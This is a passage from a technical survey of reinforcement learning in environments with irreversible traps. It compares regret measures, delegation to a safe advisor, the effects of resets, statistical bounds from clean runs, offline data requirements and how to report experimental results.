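| 2 | 5/6 | 0.1 | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 0.53 | 10²² |
| 100 | 201/202 | 0.93 | 10²⁰² |

The bound grows so quickly because the agent needs earlier answers near every state it may meet, and the number of small regions needed to cover a space rises exponentially with its dimension. With ten dimensions, the guarantee has almost no practical value. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large, and suggest that initial demonstrations could improve them. They also point out that the agent must measure distances between states perfectly, and so recognise every unfamiliar situation, which no existing method can do.

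*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but may abstain when it faces an unfamiliar input. The agent experiments only where it can be sure that an error won't be catastrophic. Its expected regret is sublinear if the inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, though the bound again depends exponentially on the dimension. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent can't experiment safely, and sublinear regret is impossible.

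### Regret on the agent's own path

In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) ask how much better an agent would have done, from each situation it reached, if it had changed its policy in some systematic way. They reject comparing the agent with a policy that had a different history. They argue that an agent in the real world can never return to an earlier state, and that a high average reward may only show that it was lucky to end up in a good part of the environment.

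Such a change is a deviation. It might alter the action in one state, or replace whatever the agent does with a fixed policy. For step *t*, let *A*ₜ be the expected discounted reward of the agent over the next *H* steps, given its history so far, and let *D*ₜ be the same quantity if it applies the deviation during those steps. Then

deviation regret = [(*D*₁ − *A*₁) + … + (*D*_T − *A*_T)]/*T*.

The first version of *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) calls an agent hindsight rational for a set of deviations if its regret for each deviation goes to 0. The term comes from earlier work on strategic games.

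Elelimy and colleagues illustrate the idea with two states. Staying gives a reward of 2 in the first state and 1 in the second, switching always gives −10, and the discount factor γ is 1/2. An agent that starts in the first state and stays there has a discounted value of 4. Once an agent has moved to the second state, staying is worth 2, while switching back and then staying is worth −10 + ½ × 4 = −8. The agent's best option is therefore to stay. If it does, it has no further deviation regret, although it earns half of what it could have earned by never leaving the first state. If γ is above 11/12, switching back is worth more than staying, so an agent that remains in the second state has deviation regret.

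A fall into a trap adds little to average deviation regret. In the heaven-or-hell environment with γ = 0.99, the wrong first action loses 100 units of discounted reward. Later steps add nothing, because no deviation helps once the agent is in hell. After a million steps, deviation regret averages 100/1,000,000 = 0.0001 per step, while ordinary regret averages 1 per step.

Like asymptotic optimality, deviation regret can even favour an agent that makes an irreversible mistake. On the machine with the scrapyard at γ = 0.95, an agent that always runs slow keeps a deviation regret of about 1.1 if *H* is long, while that of an agent that wrecks the machine goes to 0.

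Elelimy and colleagues answer several objections:

- **A deviation would have led the agent into different situations.** They accept this, and say that they intend to measure only what the agent would have preferred in the situations it actually reached. The first version adds that the agent can estimate the effect of a deviation from its own run if it acts randomly enough.
- **The measure doesn't rank agents.** They call this "a fair objection", because two agents may face different situations. In their example, going left leads to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, and going right leads to games of Go against a strong opponent. An agent that happens to go left will earn more than an excellent learner that happens to go right. Elelimy and colleagues see little sense in letting one uninformed choice decide the comparison.
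- **An agent could minimise its regret by moving somewhere where nothing remains to be learned.** They reply that *H* can grow more slowly than *T*, so that the agent has regret for staying there if a longer plan would get it out. If no deviation would help, the agent is doing the best it can.

The second reply is convincing when the agent can't know which path leads to hell, but often it can. If a sign at the fork marks the path to hell, an agent that ignores the sign still has almost no deviation regret. A slowly growing *H* doesn't change this. With *H* = √*T* and no discounting, the fall adds only 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001 to the score after a million steps. If *H* grew in proportion to *T*, for example as *T*/10, the fall's contribution would stay at 0.1.

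Deviation regret is more useful for showing that an agent has stopped learning. Elelimy and colleagues trained ten agents with PPO on a simulated swimmer that never resets. All ten improved at first but had failed by 20 million steps. The deviations were earlier saved versions of each agent's network, and the best of these nearly always did better than the failing agent when started from the same point. This comparison showed that a better policy was available to the agent, whereas a falling average would have shown only that performance had dropped.

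### Priors that make traps learnable

Kosoy keeps the best policy as the comparator and argues that only prior knowledge can solve the problem of traps. In Kosoy's view, people already have the knowledge needed for any task that a person can do, and the difficulty is passing it on to the agent.

A prior is learnable if some agent's expected regret per step goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. Heaven-or-hell with equal probabilities is not learnable, and neither is a prior with an even chance that the machine's owner has a scrapyard. But suppose an owner with a scrapyard always keeps wrecks in the yard, and the agent can look there while the machine runs slow. The agent then loses only a little reward before it knows which setting is best, so the prior is learnable even though it still contains a trap.

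An agent can begin with the actions that are safe in every environment it considers possible. Trying them rules out some environments, which may show that more actions are safe. The agent then repeats this with the larger set of actions until it either has enough safe actions for an optimal policy or gets stuck with too few. Checking whether an arbitrary prior is learnable is NP-hard. But if the prior lists suitable safe actions for each environment, an efficient algorithm can check in advance whether this procedure will work.

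In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent gets the knowledge it lacks from an advisor, who acts in its place for one step whenever it delegates. The advisor must never take a dangerous action, meaning one that lowers the best attainable long-run value, and must take a long-run optimal action with probability above some ε. An advisor can meet these conditions and still perform poorly. If no action is dangerous, even one who acts at random may qualify, so an agent that always delegates may do badly.

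In the machine example, such an advisor never chooses fast if there is a scrapyard, but chooses it with probability above ε if there isn't. If the agent sees the advisor run the machine fast once, it knows that fast is safe. If there is no scrapyard and ε = 0.1, the chance that the advisor chooses only slow in 50 delegated steps on a working machine is below 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The agent can therefore find out whether the scrapyard exists without risking the machine.

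The algorithm is a form of posterior sampling in which each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor. The agent discards hypotheses that have become very improbable, and delegates to the advisor whenever any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the planned action.

Kosoy proves that total regret grows at most in proportion to (1/(1 − γ))^(3/4), and the number of delegations at most in proportion to (1/(1 − γ))^(1/4). At γ = 0.9999, these expressions equal 1,000 and 10, but the bounds also include constant factors that increase steeply with the number of hypotheses. The proof requires finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the agent's settings depend on γ. Unlike Plaut and colleagues' guarantee, this one allows the agent to outperform its helper, but it requires a helper who never makes a fatal mistake.

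If the prior is not learnable and nobody can help, an agent can still aim for Bayes-optimality. *Computational complexity of RL with traps* points out that this goal remains well defined when vanishing regret is unattainable, but that finding a Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard when there are traps. Without traps, posterior sampling is asymptotically Bayes-optimal and runs in polynomial time if the prior is an explicit list of MDPs.

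Irreversible mistakes can make the best policy hard to compute. Suppose an agent must set a row of switches up or down, one after another, and considers several possible environments equally likely. Each environment has three winning positions, such as switch 2 up, switch 5 down and switch 9 up. The agent receives high reward forever once it sets a winning position, and low reward forever if it reaches the end of the row without setting one. Until then it learns only that it hasn't won, so its policy is a fixed list of positions. The best policy is the list that wins in the most environments, and finding it is the maximum satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. If the agent could start again after each failure, it could find a winning position by trial and wouldn't need the best list.

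### What each measure needs

The agents studied by Moldovan and Abbeel, Plaut and colleagues, and Kosoy all have some information about danger before they act, either from a prior or from a person. Deviation regret requires no such information, but it gives the agent hardly any reason to avoid a trap. The last column of the table concerns an agent that ran a working machine fast until the machine ended up in the scrapyard.

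| Measure | What it requires | Comparator | Result for the agent that lost its machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance at a given safety level | A prior over MDPs, a home state and a recall time | The best policy that keeps the way home open | Its policy breaks the constraint if the recall usually comes late |
| Regret against a mentor | A mentor, a known class of policies and a way to recognise unfamiliar states | The mentor, from the same start | 0.6 per step if the mentor runs slow, about 0 if the mentor runs fast |
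| Deviation regret | A set of deviations and a horizon | The agent itself with a changed policy, from each situation it reached | About 0 |
| Regret under a learnable prior or with a safe advisor | A suitable prior, or hypotheses about both the environment and the advisor | The best policy for the true environment | About 0.6 per step in the long run as γ approaches 1 |

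## Estimating long-run performance from finite runs

Most of the measures described so far are limits, but every experiment stops after finitely many steps. A run of 10,000 steps with an average reward of 0.8 is compatible with any long-run average, because the rewards could change at step 10,001 and stay changed. Estimating the limit therefore requires an assumption about the environment.

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) expresses this assumption as a single number, the policy's reward averaging time. This is the smallest τ such that, after any history and for every *T*, the expected average reward over the next *T* steps is within τ/*T* of the long-run average. For the two-state machine on the fast setting, τ is 1.6, the size of the bias in the broken state. After 1,000 steps, the expected average is within 0.0016 of the gain of 0.8. Chance matters more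 than the starting state here, since a single run's average typically differs from the gain by about 0.022 after 1,000 steps and 0.007 after 10,000.

No finite τ exists if the long-run average depends on what has already happened, as it does when a machine might be scrapped. Even a finite τ may be much longer than the experimenter expects. In an example from Dong and colleagues, an agent runs a service station where each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service costs $0.50 per step and slow service is free, but the arrival rate depends on the slowest service among the last dozen customers. Always serving fast earns $0.50 per step, the best possible average. An agent that tries fast service on only a few customers observes the cost but not the extra arrivals. An agent that tested fast service only occasionally never switched to it.

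### Runs with resets and runs without

An experimenter can divide a fixed number of steps into many short episodes from the same starting state or use them all in one long run. Episodes of *L* steps estimate the expected average reward over the first *L* steps. A long run estimates the average reward in whichever recurrent class the agent enters. The two designs agree if every class the agent might enter has the same average reward and *L* is much larger than τ.

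If *L* is too small, more episodes don't help. From a broken start, the fast machine averages 0.64 over ten steps, and averaging a million such episodes still gives about 0.64. A single long run, however, shows only one of the averages that the policy can produce. If the machine with the scrapyard starts broken and we run it on slow whenever it works, ten independent long runs have an 89% chance of including at least one in which the machine is scrapped.

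Resets are most misleading when they repair damage that would otherwise be permanent. The table shows the delivery robot's expected points per step if the experimenter replaces a destroyed robot only at the start of the next episode.

| Episode length in steps | Direct route | Safe route | Direct-route robots destroyed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5 | 4 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 4 | 63% |
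| 10,000 | 0.9 | 4 | Over 99.9% |
| No resets | 0 | 4 | 100% |

Resets at random times have a similar effect. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) model them in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* by sending the agent back to a starting state with probability ε at each step. These resets act like a constant chance of termination, so for a stationary policy, the long-run average with resets equals the normalised discounted value without them at γ = 1 − ε. With a reset every 1,000 steps on average, the direct route earns about 4.4 points per step and the safe route 4.0, so the direct route ranks higher, as it does at γ = 0.999 without resets.

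Sharma and colleagues put the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, which is a few seconds to a few minutes of operation. If a person intervened every few hours or days, the agent would be reset every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

### Experiments on learning without resets

Resets also affect what an agent learns. Sharma and colleagues distinguish two ways to score an agent that trains without frequent resets. Deployed evaluation tests the agent's current policy in separate episodes from the usual starting states. Continuing evaluation averages all the rewards the agent collects during training.

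The EARL benchmark has six simulated robot tasks. Each method was trained five times, with a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. A comparison agent had resets about a thousand times as often. On the peg insertion task, this agent got the maximum deployed score of 1, while none of the methods with rare resets scored above 0.02.

The two evaluations can rank methods differently. In a task where a gripper moves a mug to marked places, an ordinary learning algorithm averaged a reward of 0.012 per training step, against 0.001 for R3L, a method that deliberately moves the agent to unfamiliar states. But the ordinary algorithm had a deployed score of 0.32, against 0.96 for R3L. Sharma and colleagues explain that the ordinary algorithm has an incentive to stay at the goal and keep collecting reward, while the other methods must explore.

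The deployed score also depends on the starting states. When Sharma and colleagues started the gripper from random positions, the score of the agent trained with frequent resets fell by 37%, while the scores of two methods trained with rare resets fell by 2% and 14%.

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO on five simulated robots without resets. They ran each algorithm ten times per task, for 3 million steps per run, and scored it by its average reward over the last 10,000 steps. They repeated the training with random resets at probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 per step. The table shows how much the best of the three reset probabilities increased each algorithm's margin over a random policy.

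| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 370% | 465% | 1,384% | 9% |
| Humanoid standing up | 35% | 47% | 201% | 13% |
| Reacher | Not meaningful | 0.6% | 5% | 3% |
| Pusher | 2% | −1% | −0.4% | 0.4% |
| Modified ant | 37% | 46% | 150% | 34% |

Choosing the best of three versions favours resets somewhat, but can hardly explain the largest gains. In the humanoid task, the agent without resets spent long periods lying close to the ground, although it could have got up. Resets moved it out of that position. In the swimmer task, resets partly hid a poor description of the state. One measured angle drifted to −50 radians over the first million steps, so the agent kept receiving values it had never seen. Converting the angle to the equivalent value between −π and π improved DDPG, TD3 and SAC by between 347% and 1,608%.

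None of these five environments contains a true trap. Wan and colleagues chose weakly communicating tasks because no algorithm can guarantee a good policy otherwise. They left out Hopper, a one-legged robot that can't get up after a fall, and gave the ant's legs more range so that it could turn itself over. Their results therefore show how well agents escape from bad states, but not how well they avoid states they can't leave.

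Another experiment shows how a reset can reduce a disaster to a small penalty. A walking humanoid returned to its starting position whenever it was about to fall, and lost 10 points each time. An SAC policy trained to count rewards after the reset earned 8.0 per step and fell 164 times in 10,000 steps. A policy trained only on rewards before the fall earned 6.2 per step and fell 1.4 times on average. If every fall were final, the first policy would last about 60 steps and the second about 7,000.

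Many of these falls may not have been useful. When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty for a fall from 1 to 100, the SAC humanoid's falls dropped from 215 to about 2, while its reward before penalties stayed at 7.6 per step.

### How little a clean run proves

Suppose each step carries the same independent risk *p* of entering a trap. The chance of *n* clean steps is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

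*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned in 1983 that seeing no events does not mean the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the exact formula to calculate how many clean trials are enough to rule out a given risk. Ruling out a risk of 0.0003 takes 9,985 clean trials, so 10,000 clean steps can't rule out a risk just below 0.0003.

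At that risk, an agent takes about 3,300 steps on average to enter the trap and is practically certain to enter it within a million. The last column below gives the agent's chance of avoiding the trap for another million steps if the risk equals the bound.

| Clean steps observed | Upper bound on the risk per step | Chance of another million clean steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | About 10⁻¹³⁰ |
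| 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | About 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5% |
| 10 million | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 74% |
| 58 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 95% |

A clean run therefore supports only the claim that another run of the same length has at least a 5% chance of being clean. To raise that figure to 95% for a planned period of use, the test must last about 58 times as long as that period. The true risk may be much lower than the bound, or zero, but the clean run alone can't establish this. A designer who wants a stronger guarantee from a short test needs other evidence, such as knowledge of the mechanism that causes the failure.

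*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes an equal chance of failure in every run as a simple assumption that makes the binomial calculation possible. For an agent, this assumption often fails because the risk depends on the state. For example, the owner can scrap the machine only while it is broken. A run of 10,000 steps on the fast setting contains about 2,000 broken steps, so if the owner never scraps the machine during the run, the bound is about 0.0015 per broken step. A run of the same length on the slow setting, starting with a working machine, contains no broken steps and so gives no bound.

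If the risk is constant, a hundred independent runs of 10,000 steps provide as much evidence as one run of a million. But if a part wears out after 50,000 steps, none of the shorter runs will reveal it. The bound also applies only to the tested policy, and an agent that keeps learning may later take risks it never took during the test.

### How much data the environment requires

Even without traps, the amount of data needed varies greatly. Estimating the fast machine's gain to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,000 steps. Finding a good policy is harder because the data must also cover the alternatives.

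Zurek and colleagues study offline learning, where the agent gets a fixed set of data and can't collect more. Suppose the target is an optimal policy with a single recurrent class. Let *S* be the number of states, *H* the span of the policy's bias and μ(*s*) the fraction of time it spends in state *s*. With high probability, the gain of the learned policy falls short of the optimum by at most about

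√(*SH*/*m*),

up to constants and logarithmic factors, if the data contain at least *m*μ(*s*) samples of the target policy's action in every state *s*, plus a number proportional to the square of its hitting radius. The hitting radius is the expected time the policy takes to reach a central state from the worst starting state, with the centre chosen to make this time as short as possible. For the fast machine, the centre is the working state and the radius is 2.5 steps.

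The additional samples are needed even in transient states, where μ(*s*) is 0. In Zurek and colleagues' example, the reward is always 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. Each state has a "stay" action that never changes the state and a "leave" action that changes it with probability 1/*m* in the first state and 1/*T* in the second. The best policy stays in the first state and leaves the second.

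Suppose the data contain *m* samples of each action in the first state and *T* of each in the second. If *m* and *T* are large, there is about a 14% chance that no sample shows a successful departure. The learner then can't tell the actions apart and may choose to leave the first state and stay in the second, which gives a long-run average of 0. This can happen even if *m* is a billion, because the dangerous transition may be correspondingly rare. With enough data from the second state, the learner would know how to get back, and the amount needed hardly grows with *m*.

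The theorem assumes a weakly communicating MDP with finitely many states and actions, known rewards and independent samples of each transition. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that requiring data from every state may be limiting in practice.

*Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* drops the assumption of independent samples. Its data come from one run of a policy that gives every action a positive probability. The paper's value-based method finds a policy within ε of the best gain, with high probability, after a number of steps proportional to

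*t*_hit + *t*_cov *H*/ε + *H*²/(*d*ε²),

up to logarithmic factors. Here *H* is the span of the optimal action values, *t*_hit is the expected time to leave the transient states, *t*_cov is the expected time to try every action in every recurrent state, and *d* is the fraction of time spent on the rarest such combination.

If the two-state machine's operator tosses a fair coin to choose fast or slow, the rarest combination is waiting for repair. It occurs in 11% of steps, so *d* is 11%, and *H* is 2. The last term is 36/ε², or 360,000 for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. If breakdowns were a hundred times rarer, *d* would fall to about 0.1% and the last term would be over a hundred times larger. The bound for a second method, based on policy gradients, grows like 1/ε⁴.

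In weakly communicating MDPs, the user must know quantities such as *t*_hit and *d* in advance to set up the algorithm. In communicating MDPs, a version of the value-based method does not require these quantities and has a built-in stopping rule. Neither version is suitable for an environment with traps, because the policy that collects the data keeps trying every action.

### What to report

A single mean is a poor summary when runs fall into groups. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues describe an algorithm that learns to drive a car up a hill. On average, its agents need about 425 steps to reach the top, but most need about 500 and some only 250. They recommend reporting percentiles, such as the 5th and 95th, when the distribution is not normal. If the runs end in a few distinct recurrent classes, it is clearer to list the average in each class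 and the number of runs that reached it. With few runs, the probability of reaching a class remains uncertain. If eight of ten broken machines return to work, for example, a 95% confidence interval for the probability of repair runs from 44% to 97%.

Averages over tasks can mislead in the same way. Wan and colleagues found that subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward improved SAC by 158% on average over 15 tasks. Nearly all of this improvement came from the swimmer task, and the average improvement over the other 14 was about 7%.

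If an environment may contain traps, a report should give the number of runs still outside a trap at several times, and the reward those runs had collected by then. A run that ends before the agent enters a trap shows only that the agent lasted at least that long. If no run enters a trap, the report should give an upper bound on the risk instead of zero, and state how often the agent could have entered one.

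The length of the run and the averaging window also affect the result. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step for 2.9 million steps and nothing for the next 100,000. Its average is 0.58 over the whole run but 0 over the last 10,000 steps. Wan and colleagues saw this kind of failure in the reacher task without resets, where DDPG found a decent policy and then failed catastrophically in half of their runs. Reporting both averages would reveal the failure, and reporting the running average at several run lengths would show whether it is still falling, as it does for the robot on the direct route.

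How the experimenter chose the algorithm's settings also matters. Wan and colleagues plot results for the settings with the highest average over the last 10,000 steps. This is a reasonable way to compare what algorithms can achieve, but someone with only one run can't try several settings and keep the best.

Without the principled measure of non-ergodicity that Baumann and colleagues call for, an experimenter can check whether the averages of independent runs get closer together as the runs get longer. The averages do get closer for the fast machine without the scrapyard. When the scrapyard is included and the broken machine is run slow whenever it works, the standard deviation of the averages stays near 0.24 however long the runs are. But this check will miss a trap too rare to appear in any run. It will also miss a trap that catches every run, because the averages then all approach the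 same low value.
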